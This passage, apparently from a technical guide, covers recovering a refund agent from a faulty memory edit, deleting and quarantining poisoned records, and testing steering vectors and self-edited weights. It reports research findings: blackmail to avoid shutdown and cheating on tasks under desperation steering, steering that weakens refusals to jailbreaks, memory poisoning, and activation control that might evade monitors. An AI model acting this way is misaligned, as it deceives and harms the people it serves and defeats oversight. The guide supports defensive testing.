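All these methods depend on links that somebody recorded at the time. Ding and colleagues point out that summarizing often destroys these links, because a summary can merge many sources without listing any. Without the links, the shop can use dates to find and review every memory that the agent wrote or rewrote after the faulty edit. This takes longer and will include many harmless records, but it is probably manageable for three weeks of one agent's notes.

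### Deleting a record and its copies

A request to delete information covers more than a correction does. Suppose a customer asks the shop to forget a home address, and the agent has stored the conclusion that the customer lives too far away for same-day delivery. That conclusion may well be true, so a correction would leave it in place, but it still reveals something about the address. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) counts a deletion as correct only if the message and everything the model derived from it are gone. Certificates are not enough for this, because they omit sources that a conclusion does not need. *MemShift* (2026) similarly argues that when people withdraw consent, the system needs the full set of dependencies, which a log of what the agent read only approximates.

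Even the original text can be hard to remove. Deleted rows can remain in unused parts of the database, deleted entries can stay in the search index, and backups still contain the deleted data. Version 2.2.1 of mem0, a memory system for agents, copies the text of a deleted memory into its history table. Deleting a turn of conversation also leaves any memories based on it in place. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a test in which a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns.

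Ding and colleagues add cached prompts to the list of places to clear. They also warn against treating gradual forgetting as deletion, because some systems only lower a memory's ranking as it gets older, and the right query can still retrieve it. In work they review, supposedly forgotten information came back when a question used another name for something or combined several facts. A tester should therefore ask for the customer's address indirectly as well as directly, for example by asking which customers live on a certain street.

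Deletion also conflicts with the version history that makes rollback easy, because every old version may hold another copy of the deleted data. Ding and colleagues note that data can't be deleted on request from a log designed so that nobody can alter it. The shop can avoid much of the problem by keeping rules and customer data in separate files. It can then keep the history of the refund rule indefinitely and let old versions of customer records expire. Sah and colleagues recommend precautions for the earlier states their method saves, including encryption, limited retention and the removal of sensitive details.

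### Quarantine

Sometimes nobody knows yet whether a record is wrong. The Norpost note could turn out to be true, and deleting it would then lose useful information. Quarantine keeps the record but stops the agent from relying on it until someone has checked it.

*MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) describes a memory system that attaches labels such as "suspected" or "refuted" to possibly poisoned records and leaves their text unchanged. Each label is cryptographically signed, and later evidence can change a record's current label without erasing earlier ones. Saidi tested the system with 100 questions for which an attacker had planted false passages. When the system ignored the labels, planted passages were among the top five search results for 94 of the questions, and the agent answered 40% correctly. When it used the labels, no planted passage reached the top five and accuracy rose to 65%. Four of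 18,808 clean records ended up with a damaging label.

The system's own author reported these results, and they may not carry over to honest mistakes. The detector looks for several passages from one session that begin with the same unusual wording, and a single mistaken note about Norpost wouldn't fit that pattern. Saidi also stresses that a valid signature shows who authorized a record, not whether the record is true. The only way to delete anything from the system is to wipe its entire memory, so it would need changes before a shop could use it for customer data.

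### How much evidence a recovery needs

Showing that an agent has recovered takes much more evidence than showing that someone can attack it. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, one successful path is enough to establish an attack, but a claim of recovery must cover every relevant place where the bad influence could become active again. If the Norpost note might have been copied into five places, and a search of each place has a 95% chance of finding any copy there, the chance of a complete clean-up could be as low as 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 77%.

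The survey also distinguishes between stopping an event and repairing its cause. A spending limit could block a mistaken refund but leave the note that led to it in memory, where it could cause another. A test that counts only blocked refunds would record this as a success. The survey therefore recommends testing again after the agent has resumed learning, since the agent may copy a leftover note into new records.

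There is little published evidence of this kind. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, which covers 683 papers, calls the evidence on repairing descendants sparse. Ding and colleagues found no work in their own collection that reported how often recovery from corrupted stored state succeeded or what resources it required.

### A rollback checklist for the refund record

1. Send all missing-parcel cases to a person, and stop the agent from writing new memories. Otherwise it may create more descendants during the clean-up.

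2. Copy the current files and logs before changing anything. The copy is evidence of what happened, and the shop will need it if the rollback itself goes wrong.

3. Reverse the faulty edit and keep the gift card rule. Read the merged file from start to finish.

4. End open sessions and start new ones, because a conversation already under way may still have the faulty rule in its prompt.

5. Follow the provenance links from the faulty rule. Where there are none, review everything the agent wrote after the edit, including case summaries and helper agents' notes. Withdraw the Norpost note and anything based on it, rebuild the search index, and put back only what someone has checked. If transcripts from those weeks went into training data, flag them for whoever manages the model's weights.

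6. List every refund that the agent paid under the faulty rule, using the payment provider's records and not the agent's memory. No file restoration brings this money back. Some of the parcels really were lost, so a person has to check each case against the carrier's later reports. For the rest, the shop can write off the loss or ask the customer to repay it. Either way, the original payment stays in the accounts, and any repayment is a new transaction.

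7. Leave the payment records as they are when restoring the agent's memory. If they also went back three weeks, the agent could find an order that looks unpaid and refund it again. Ding and colleagues describe a similar danger when an agent restarts from a saved state: it may word a repeated request slightly differently, so the outside service treats it as new. The payment service should accept only one refund for each claim, whatever the wording of the request.

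8. Run the protected cases, and add cases in which the delivery status is unavailable. Word some of them so that they would retrieve the Norpost note if a copy remained. Compare the results with those saved from before the faulty edit. A 1% limit on the failure rate again requires 299 clean cases.

9. Let the agent write memories again, and repeat the tests a week later and a month later. If the mistaken refunds return, search the new records first, then look for an older copy that the clean-up missed.

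## Testing and ending changes made while the model runs

Instead of changing the refund agent's files, the shop could use a steering vector to make the agent check deliveries. A manager can't read a vector the way they read a memory record, so the shop has to judge it by running the agent with the vector on and off. The software can end the change by no longer adding the vector, but cached results and text from the steered period can still affect the agent.

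### Ways to intervene in a running model

Adding a steering vector v, scaled by α, changes a layer's activations from h to h′ = h + αv. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If h = (2, −1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 3, then h′ = (3.8, 1.4). Because v has length 1, the dot product h · v measures how much of h lies in the direction of v. The change raises it from 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4 to 3.8 × 0.6 + 1.4 × 0.8 = 3.4.

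The software can also suppress a direction, which means removing however much of it the activations contain:

h′ = h − (h · v)v.

In the example this gives (1.76, −1.32), whose dot product with v is zero. Subtracting 3v would have made the dot product −2.6 and pushed the model towards the opposite behaviour. Either operation can depend on a condition, and *EasySteer* (2025) includes one in its formula. The shop could use a condition to steer only conversations about missing parcels, but it would then have to test the condition as well as the vector.

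Editing the attention cache is risky because each entry depends on the tokens before it. In *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) limited the model Qwen3-4B to its latest 8,192 tokens and measured its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual next token. When they cut the older entries out of the cache, the loss rose from about 3.04 to 8.85, which makes the actual next token roughly 330 times less probable on (geometric) average. Rebuilding the cache from the remaining text brought the loss back to 3.02.

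Decoding settings such as temperature are easier to change, and so is reasoning effort, a setting on many commercial models that controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. Each new value still needs the same tests as any other candidate. The last kind of intervention adjusts some of the weights during a session and discards the adjustments at the end.

| Intervention | Can an agent trigger it? | Access required |
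|---|---|---|
| Adding or suppressing a direction | Only through a tool or automatic rule that the operator has built | The model's activations |
| Editing the attention cache | Only through a tool or automatic rule that the operator has built | The cache |
| Changing temperature or reasoning effort | Yes, if the harness lets the agent choose settings for later requests or helper agents | The provider's ordinary settings |
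| Adjusting weights during a session | Yes, if the operator has switched on learning and the agent's output supplies the training text | The weights in memory |

### Models that steer themselves

Models have a little control over their activations without any tool. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told models to think about a word, or not to think about it, while writing an unrelated sentence. The choice of instruction shifted the models' activations. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An (2025) showed models sentences with labels that depended on the activations each sentence produced. The models learned to report and control their activations, but only along a limited set of directions.

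It is unclear how much these models were consulting their internal states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) points out that the earlier experiments did not require them to. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) considers whether models' control over their activations could be a problem for safety monitors. Such control would not let the refund agent apply the shop's vector by itself.

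An operator can give it that ability. In *Machinic Psychopharmacology*, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute offered Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B a tool that applied any of 40 steering vectors, for states such as calm, focus and intoxication. (An earlier experiment had given Kimi K2 a similar tool.) In about 1,000 attempts at maths problems where steering was optional, neither Qwen model used the tool. When the instructions required steering, the smaller model's accuracy fell by up to 42 percentage points, while the larger model's barely changed.

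The models behaved differently when a simulated user rejected every answer for five rounds. Qwen3-8B then steered itself in up to 68% of runs, and its second most common choice was a vector called "dumbed_down". Black and Bloom did most of this work in two or three days and call it rough, so the exact rates may not hold up. Still, in control runs where the tool secretly did nothing, the models often wrote as if it had affected them, so a tester shouldn't ask an agent whether a vector worked.

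### Effect, strength and a random comparison

The tester should first measure how the effect of steering changes with its strength. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that weak steering did little and strong steering made the output incoherent. There may also be no single strength that suits all inputs. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which a fixed strength worked poorly across them.

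*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) suggests choosing a steering strength in two steps. The tester first finds the strength at which output breaks down, for example by repeating a few tokens whatever the prompt. The tester then picks a strength below that point which has the largest effect while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit.

Here is how that might look for the refund agent, with invented figures:

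| Strength α | Checks first when a parcel is missing | Same, with random vectors (average) | Correctly refunds broken goods | Unreadable replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 96% | 0% |
| 2 | 71% | 42% | 95% | 0% |
| 4 | 92% | 44% | 94% | 0% |
| 6 | 94% | 51% | 78% | 6% |
| 8 | 70% | 55% | 41% | 35% |

A strength of 4 is the sensible choice. Going to 6 gains two points on missing parcels and loses sixteen on broken goods.

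The random vectors have the same length as the real one. Any large push to the activations may change what the agent does, so comparing the real vector with random ones shows how much of its effect comes from its direction. One random vector is too few for this comparison. If the tester uses 19, a vector no better than random has a 1 in 20 chance of beating them all.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, use a closer comparison. They shuffle the examples with and without the desired behaviour into two arbitrary groups, then build a vector from those groups. The shop could do the same with the conversations in which the agent checked first and those in which it paid straight away, then rescale the new vector to the length of the original one.

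After choosing a steering strength, the tester should keep it fixed and test it on new cases. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this for four steering methods in *FaithSteer-BENCH*. They prefer a strength that still works when changed slightly to one that works well only at its exact value. On questions that test for hallucination (made-up answers), a difference-of-averages vector raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy from 58% to 84%. The same method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy only from 52% to 56%, so a result on one model is weak evidence about another. Small changes to the prompt can also affect the result. Adding a role description lowered the steered Llama model's main control score from 0.78 to 0.67. The unsteered model scored 0.59 on ordinary prompts.

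Some systems limit strength automatically. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026), which steers agents with stored vectors, compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering. It uses the strongest setting that keeps their KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, below a limit. If steering changes the probabilities of two tokens from 90% and 10% to 70% and 30%, the divergence is

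0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.116.

A tight limit could block the change the shop wants, because the vector has to shift the probabilities sharply when the agent chooses between a lookup and a refund. The limit makes more sense on unrelated requests. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) applies it there and discards any setting whose average divergence on ordinary instructions exceeds 0.1.

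### General ability

Yang and colleagues ran 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to bring out a given concept, and another model rated on a scale from 0 to 2 how clearly the concept appeared, whether the answer was relevant and whether it was fluent. They also tested knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, bias and refusals. This is part of their result for the smaller model:

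| Method | Gain in target concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Loss of fluency, English | Loss of fluency, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Difference-of-averages vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| A-PSR (a trained vector with varying strength) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
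| LoRA adapter | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The shop's vector is a difference of averages. In this test, such a vector had a third of the effect of a written instruction and reduced relevance more than twice as much. On both models, any steering method that had a larger effect than the written instruction also did more harm when all side effects were combined.

That is a strong reason to try the two-sentence refund record before the vector, and to include the record as a comparison in every test. But the targets were concepts to express in an answer, and the habit of checking a delivery may respond differently. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that an operator can adjust the strength of steering continuously and reach larger effects than the instruction produced.

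Most methods kept their intended effect in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, but for 11 of the 13 methods compared, relevance fell more in those languages than in English. A shop with foreign customers could miss this loss if it tested only whether the agent checked deliveries.

### Refusals and other safety behaviour

A steering vector unrelated to safety can change how a model responds to harmful requests. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models towards traits such as openness and self-awareness and gave them 100 harmful requests. Steering usually changed the share of plain requests that the models answered by less than 15 percentage points. When the requests used simple tricks to get round refusals, the share rose by as much as 57 points or fell by as much as 50, depending on the vector.

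The size of the change depended on geometry more than on the trait's meaning. Li and colleagues measured a refusal direction r, the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. In five of the six models, the overlap between a steering vector and r accounted for at least 85% of the variation in the vector's effect on safety. (The exception was the smallest model.) This suggests a cheap check before any conversation takes place. If r has length 1, the tester computes v · r and can remove the overlap:

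v′ = v − (v · r)r.

Li and colleagues found that this consistently reduced the effect on harmful requests. The tester needs to repeat the earlier tests on the new vector, since the removed part may also have helped with deliveries. An overlap in the other direction could also make the agent turn away customers with honest claims.

A steering vector can be dangerous even when no attacker controls it. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested vectors that a company might apply to its own model for harmless reasons. One vector raised the rate at which three models produced valid JSON, a structured data format, from 61–69% of test cases to 69–81%. Another reduced refusals of harmless requests, from 18% to 1% in one model. Both also made the models more likely to answer harmful requests. Automated attacks that keep rewording a request succeeded nearly 99% of the time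 in some cases. Xiong and colleagues say this happened because steering made the model less likely to refuse in the first few words of its reply, and it then tended to continue as it had begun.

They also cite work in which even random directions weakened safety. The random vectors from the strength test should therefore also go through the safety tests, to show whether a smaller push would avoid the damage or whether this particular direction causes it.

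Steering a model can change more than its refusals. Siu and colleagues steered three models to reduce hallucination, reduce bias or suppress refusals, one at a time, and measured how their other safety behaviours changed. Social behaviours, such as uncritical agreement with the user, worsened by up to 76%. Steering against hallucination moved political answers 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Anthropic found that steering a model towards desperation made it more likely to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, or to cheat on a programming task it couldn't solve. Tests of the refund agent should include cases where the agent might falsely claim to have checked a delivery, or give a customer's address to an angry caller.

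### Long tasks and combined interventions

More checking doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reports that, for five models in three kinds of task, adding a vector reduced tool calls and suppressing the same direction increased them. The extra calls did not improve results overall and made them worse in most settings. The shop therefore has to follow each case through to the final payment or handover.

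The test also has to cover the whole tool call. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) switched models from one tool to another with a vector built from two or three example requests per tool. Steering only at the last layer affected only the first token of the output. It couldn't switch between two tools whose names both began with "get", because the model went on to write the original name. If the shop's tools had similar names, such as "order_status" and "order_refund", a test of only the first token could count a refund as a delivery check.

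The effect can also change partway through a long answer. McKenzie and colleagues steered models towards irrelevant topics and found that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes broke off the digression and started again while the vector was still on. It did so successfully in 3.8% of 4,877 answers, while four smaller models did so in under 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. The recovery could be incomplete, and one corrected explanation of probability still referred to a law of optics. So an agent could follow the vector when it looks up the delivery and stop following it ten steps later.

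Interventions can reinforce or cancel one another. Suppose the shop adds a second vector, w, to make the agent friendlier. Both vectors have length 1 and are added at strength 4, and v · w = −0.5. The total push along v is then 4 + 4 × (−0.5) = 2, half the push the shop tested. In the invented table, that would lower delivery checks from 92% to 71%.

Prompts also interact with steering. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track whenever it went off-topic, the share of answers with a restart rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. A manager who adds a similar sentence to the refund agent's instructions could weaken the vector's effect without changing the vector, so the tests have to use the prompt, vectors and decoding settings that will be used together. A vector applied on every call also needs as many test cases as a stored record that affects every call.

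### Weights that change during a session

In test-time training, a model stores what it has just read by updating some of its weights as it works. This helps with long documents because the information remains after the text has left the attention cache. But an agent mostly reads its own output, and Luo and colleagues investigated what happens when a model trains on that.

One experiment compared two copies of the same model. Each read about 8,000 tokens of a real book and then generated text until the stream reached about 128,000 tokens. One copy kept a small weight update after every 1,024 generated tokens, while the other discarded these updates. At intervals, both predicted later passages of the book. Keeping the updates increased the loss by 3.01 for the model labelled 125M, 6.00 for the 760M model and 0.40 for the 3B model. An increase of 3.01 makes the right token about 20 times less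 probable on average.

The damage comes from a loop in which the model trains on a passage it wrote, and the changed model then writes the next one. Any fault in one passage becomes slightly more likely in the next, until the smallest model writes almost nothing but repeated phrases. When a frozen copy wrote all the training text, so that the updates couldn't affect it, more than 98% of the damage disappeared in the two smaller models. Training on machine-written text was therefore not enough to cause the failure.

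Ordinary checks can miss the problem. A typical update made the model better at predicting the passage it had just trained on but worse at predicting the next real one. The harm was also very uneven. Near the end of the streams, training on a passage had almost no effect in the median case, but it raised the loss by more than 0.5 in 12 of 72 cases, all from four of the 24 recorded streams.

Resetting the weights every eight passages removed 94% of the damage but kept only 44% of the benefit of training on real text. Replacing 33 of the 105 generated passages with real text left 6% of the damage when the real passages were evenly spaced and about 60% when they were clumped together.

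Luo and colleagues' own method, Settlement, tests each update before keeping it. If W is the current set of weights, δ the proposed update and q a real passage that played no part in producing it, the system keeps the update only when

L(q; W + δ) ≤ L(q; W),

where L is the loss. On generated text, it kept 22 of 936 updates for the smallest model and 18 of 312 for the next, and the final loss was almost the same as with no updates at all. On real text it kept 89 of 113, and the model improved. The test therefore does more than reject everything, but it requires a supply of text that someone knows to be genuine.

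Settlement tests each update on top of those already accepted. This avoids a problem that appeared in one variant, where the system tested all the updates against the same starting weights and then applied their sum. All 113 updates passed, but together they raised the loss by 1.09 compared with making no updates.

Luo and colleagues then tested agents in a simulated web shop. An agent that kept every update found exactly the right product in 10.5% of tasks, compared with 16.0% for one that never learned. Yet its average reward rose from 0.33 to 0.44, so a tester watching only the reward would have thought it was improving. With Settlement, which here compared rewards on ten validation tasks, the agent succeeded in 18.5% of tasks. That figure may be too high, because the researchers did not ensure that the validation tasks differed from those in the final test.

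The last experiment used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. Qwen3.8-27B attempted 140 tasks from the benchmark's "seen" set and then 134 from its "unseen" set while learning from its own actions. Every 25 tasks, Settlement ran the current model and an updated copy on the same 20 validation tasks, and kept the copy only if it completed more of them. The table gives averages over three runs.

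| Treatment of updates | Size of updates | Success on seen tasks | Success on unseen tasks | Batches of updates kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard all | – | 77.6% | 86.8% | None |
| Keep all | 8 | 59.5% | 27.6% | All |
| Settlement | 8 | 76.9% | 91.0% | 12 of 36 |
| Keep all | 16 | 42.1% | 18.7% | All |
| Settlement | 16 | 76.7% | 90.0% | 7 of 36 |

The averages for keeping all updates don't show that, at each size, two of the three runs completed none of the 134 unseen tasks. Settlement prevented that, but three runs aren't enough to show that it beats learning nothing, and it did slightly worse on the seen tasks. It also requires many validation attempts, up to 480 for a run with 12 decisions and 274 tasks.

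If the refund agent learned this way, its own unjustified refunds would become training examples for more of them. The shop would have to test it independently on cases that people had decided. For just a few conversations about parcels, the shop would do better to leave such learning off.

### Ending the intervention

Suppose the shop has tried the refund vector for one afternoon and now wants the ordinary agent back.

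The operator first removes the vector from every server that runs the model, along with any file that would reload it the next morning. The control for removing it has to be outside the agent. Black and Bloom gave their models a tool to clear the steering, but models that had steered themselves too strongly often couldn't call it. The researchers had to add a monitor that cleared the vector the first time a model's output broke down and ended the session the second time. The shop would be safer with a fixed expiry time, so that the vector turns off at six o'clock unless somebody renews it.

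Next, the operator discards the attention caches from the afternoon. Black and Bloom showed that these caches keep a trace of the steering. They applied a vector while a model read a conversation with no meaningful reply in it, switched the vector off, and asked the model to pick the vector from ten options. Qwen3-32B gave the right option a probability up to 14.3 percentage points higher with the old cache than with the steering cleared from it. With the steering cleared, its answers were close to chance.

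Such a trace could also reach other customers, because every conversation with the refund agent begins with the same instructions and can reuse the same cache entry. If the server computed that entry with the vector on and didn't record this, an unsteered conversation could reuse it. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rates caches and weights as the kinds of memory with the weakest support for auditing and deletion, so clearing the whole cache is safer than searching it for affected entries.

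The agent then needs a clean context, because the model will still read whatever it wrote under steering. Luo and colleagues found that reading badly repetitive text raised a model's loss on real passages by 1.6, even without weight updates. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it openly corrected itself only 7–13.5% of the time. The shop should close the afternoon's conversations and start new ones from the customers' own messages and the order records.

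Finally, the operator confirms that the agent behaves as it did before the trial. This works best if the operator saved its answers to, say, 100 fixed prompts beforehand, with the software always picking the most probable token. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds a control run with the steering code in place and α set to zero. If the answers from that run differ from the saved ones, something other than the vector has changed, such as the software that serves the model.

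Rounding can change an answer even with these settings, so perfect agreement may be impossible. The operator should run the unsteered agent twice before the trial to see how many answers differ without steering. If 3 of the 100 differ, 4 differences after the trial are not a concern, but 30 are. Weights adjusted during a session allow a stricter test, because once they are restored, the numbers in memory should match the original file exactly. The operator should run the protected refund cases last, because matching answers to single prompts don't show that a long case ends correctly.

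### What survives a reset

None of these steps undoes what the agent stored or did that afternoon. If it saved a memory that "customers on Mill Lane often report missing parcels", that memory will load in tomorrow's conversations, and the shop has to trace it like any other descendant. The shop also has to trace case summaries and messages to helper agents. The harness can make tracing much easier by recording the vector and its strength next to everything the agent writes.

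Training on transcripts can carry the effect into the weights. *S3-CoT* (2026) does this on purpose, steering a model towards shorter reasoning and collecting the results as training data. If the shop later trains an adapter on all its transcripts, it could accidentally create a lasting change from a vector it used for only one afternoon.

Removing the vector does not take back money that customers have already received or settle the cases still waiting for a person to review them. If the vector made the agent too suspicious, someone has to find the customers whose claims the agent wrongly held up and pay them.

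## Testing whether an agent's change to its own weights is an improvement

A model can also permanently change its own weights by writing its own fine-tuning data or by editing the weight file directly. Either way, it can produce many candidate changes, and some useless ones will score well by luck.

### Writing its own training data

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, describe how SEAL, the 2025 system mentioned earlier, does this. The model writes fine-tuning examples and chooses settings for the training run, together called a self-edit. A training program then updates the weights on these examples in the ordinary way. The model first has to learn to write useful self-edits through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results.

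The refund agent could turn the shop's refund policy into 300 questions and answers and suggest how many times to train on them. A manager could read them before training and remove any that misstate the policy, but reading them doesn't show what the model will learn. The later experiments by Luo and colleagues are a reason for caution, because very few of the updates that models made from their own writing passed a test on genuine text.

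### Editing the numbers directly

Direct editing of weights by language models is newer. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a much smaller model with 0.8 billion weights, better at mathematics without training it. The small model often repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. Astra traced the repetition to one direction in the output of two layers and subtracted that direction from 0.016% of the weights. The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

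Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that the edit reduced repetition and added no mathematical ability. The share of answers that hit the token limit fell from 93% to 33%. Astra made almost no difference on another small model that rarely repeats itself. Maier also notes that Takehi and colleagues did not compare the edit with simpler ways to stop repetition, such as different decoding settings.

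Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, made part of that comparison while repeating the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5. Claude's edits raised the score from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%. Part of each edit multiplied the numbers from which the model computes its token scores by a constant, which has the same effect on the probabilities as dividing the temperature by that constant. This part alone raised the score to about 21%, accounting for roughly a third of the gain. A shop could get that third by editing a configuration file, so it should try such settings before accepting a change to the weights.

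### A small model that edits itself

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-WSP*, had Qwen3.5-0.8B edit its own weights. The model works in a loop:

1. It receives a list of the 318 blocks of weights it may edit, with its results on some practice questions, and picks one or two blocks.
2. It sees statistics and sample values from those blocks and proposes an edit, such as multiplying 16 numbers by −0.5.
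3. A fixed program applies the edit to a copy of the model and runs the copy on two batches of practice questions.
4. If the copy does no worse on either batch and gains enough answers overall, it replaces the current model and proposes the next edit.

Ling and colleagues used two versions of this loop. One listed the blocks in random order, used 32 questions per batch and required a gain of one answer. The other listed them by layer, used 128 questions per batch and required a gain of three.

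In the best results, accuracy rose from 11.8% to 62.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 7.0% to 32.2% on MATH-500. One edited model that differed from the original in only 16 numbers reached 24.2% on MATH-500.

These figures come from the best of many runs. To find out what an ordinary run achieves, Ling and colleagues also picked several "spot-check runs" in advance and tested them regardless of how they turned out. The table compares the best runs with the spot-check runs for models that started from the original weights and used the list ordered by layer.

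| Test | Original model | Best selected model | Gain of best model | Average gain of six spot-check runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11.8% | 61.0% | 49.2 points | 24.7 points |
| MATH-500 | 7.0% | 24.7% | 17.7 points | 7.7 points |

The average run gained half as much as the best run on GSM8K and less than half as much on MATH-500. Gains on GSM8K also varied widely. On separate validation questions, 11 of the 24 runs gained more than 23 points, while the other 13 gained less than 10.

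Of the 11,580 edits the model proposed, 69% were invalid, mostly because they repeated an earlier edit or rescaled a whole block, which the instructions forbade. The program kept 12% of the valid edits, but many of those did harm. With the random list, accuracy on the validation questions fell in more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit. Larger batches helped, but accuracy still fell in a third of such rounds on the MATH questions.

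Ling and colleagues also replaced the model with a program that picked edits at random. Under the random list's rules and with the same number of edits, the best randomly edited model scored 32.8% on GSM8K, against 31.9% for the best self-edited one. On MATH-500, random search found no improvement, while self-editing reached 17.3%. With about 70% more edits, random search reached 13.6%. So the model's proposals were better than chance on MATH-500, the harder test, but not on GSM8K. The researchers didn't try random search with the ordered list, so we don't know whether it could match the 62.2%.

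Random edits can help this model because its main fault, failing to finish answers, is easy to disrupt. The original model leaves about 90% of its answers unfinished, and almost every answer that an edit corrected was one it had never finished. Random edits would probably help much less in a model whose main fault was harder to disrupt.

The model also showed little sign of becoming better at improving itself. An editor that kept the original weights did about as well on average as one that changed along with the solver. In spot checks that continued the best models for eight more rounds, progress mostly stalled. On MATH-500, one run gained three points, one ended where it began and one fell from 28.4% to 23.4%.

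### Selection by luck

The danger of trying many useless candidates grows quickly when the test is noisy. If the refund agent tries 12 useless edits to its weights and each has a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.8<sup>12</sup> ≈ 93%.

A 20% chance that a useless edit passes is realistic, because Self-WSP's rule resembles the one in Self-Harness, which a useless edit passes about a quarter of the time. Some of Self-WSP's rounds allowed exactly 12 valid edits.

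The share of accepted edits that help also depends on how rare helpful edits are. Suppose 5 of every 100 edits help, and a helpful edit passes the test 80% of the time. The table shows how many edits would remain, on average, after each test on new cases.

| Stage | Helpful edits left | Useless edits left | Share that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| After one test | 4 | 19 | 17% |
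| After two tests | 3.2 | 3.8 | 46% |
| After three tests | 2.6 | 0.8 | 77% |

After one test, five in six accepted edits are useless, even though the test accepts a much larger share of helpful edits than of useless ones. Repeating the test on the same cases would help less than testing on new cases, because a useless edit that happened to suit the original cases may pass again.

When an agent tests several edits and picks the best, luck also inflates the winning score. If the agent handles 80% of refund cases correctly, its score on 100 cases varies by about 4 percentage points (one standard deviation). If it tries 12 edits that change nothing and tests each on a different 100 cases, the best will score about 86.5% on average, which looks like an improvement of more than six points even though there was none.

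Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, show that the gap between development and held-out scores can be large. They had Astra edit two small models in 16 searches. In one search for better mathematics, the best edit gained 29.7 points on the development questions, which Astra used to choose its edits, but lost 0.35 points on the held-out questions. In a search for better scientific programming, an edit gained 38.9 points in development and nothing on the held-out tasks.

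These gaps also have causes other than luck. The mathematics model already solved 97.7% of the held-out questions, so it could gain at most 2.3 points. The programming edit had to pass individual software tests during development, but the final evaluation required complete chains of working code. A shop could make the same mistake by practising on single replies when it needs the agent to complete whole refund cases.

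In 6 of the 16 searches, Astra kept the original weights. The edits it discarded would have changed held-out scores by between −1.1 and +1.0 points, so discarding them lost at most 1.0 point in any search.

### Reserved problems and the choice to withdraw

Fan and colleagues tested self-editing in larger models, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights. Each model could examine its weights, write code to change them and run itself on practice problems up to 20 times. The software blocked the models from using gradients or training.

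Their tests were paired, with the same random seeds for the edited and unedited models, and each problem could have several answers. If d<sub>i</sub> is the share of correct answers to problem i with the edit minus the share without it, the estimated gain is the average of d<sub>i</sub> over all m problems. Its standard error, which measures the uncertainty due to chance, is

s / √m,

where s is the standard deviation of the d<sub>i</sub>. Halving the uncertainty therefore takes four times as many problems.

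In the first set of sessions, the model alone decided whether to submit its edit. The 27B model submitted an edit that had gained 7.3 points on its own 39 practice problems, but the edit gained 1.1 points on 490 unseen problems.

Fan and colleagues then added a check. They reserved 300 problems that the model could neither read nor use. When the model had settled on an edit, the software ran it once on 256 of these problems, and the model then chose to submit or withdraw it. These are the first eight sessions:

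| Session | Decision | Gain on reserved problems | Gain on 490 unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Submit | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Submit | +6.6 | +4.0 |
| 3 | Withdraw | No edit to check | – |
| 4 | Withdraw | No edit to check | – |
| 5 | Withdraw | +0.2 | – |
| 6 | Withdraw | +0.2 | – |
| 7 | Withdraw | No edit to check | – |
| 8 | Submit | +2.5 | +6.6 |

The gain in session 8 is good evidence of a real improvement. Its 95% confidence interval is 5.0 to 8.1 points, too far above zero to be explained by chance, even with three edits submitted. The edit added 0.5 to one setting in all 48 layers of one type, and the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. The model withdrew without submitting an edit in five of the eight sessions, so testers should expect "no change" to be a common and acceptable result.

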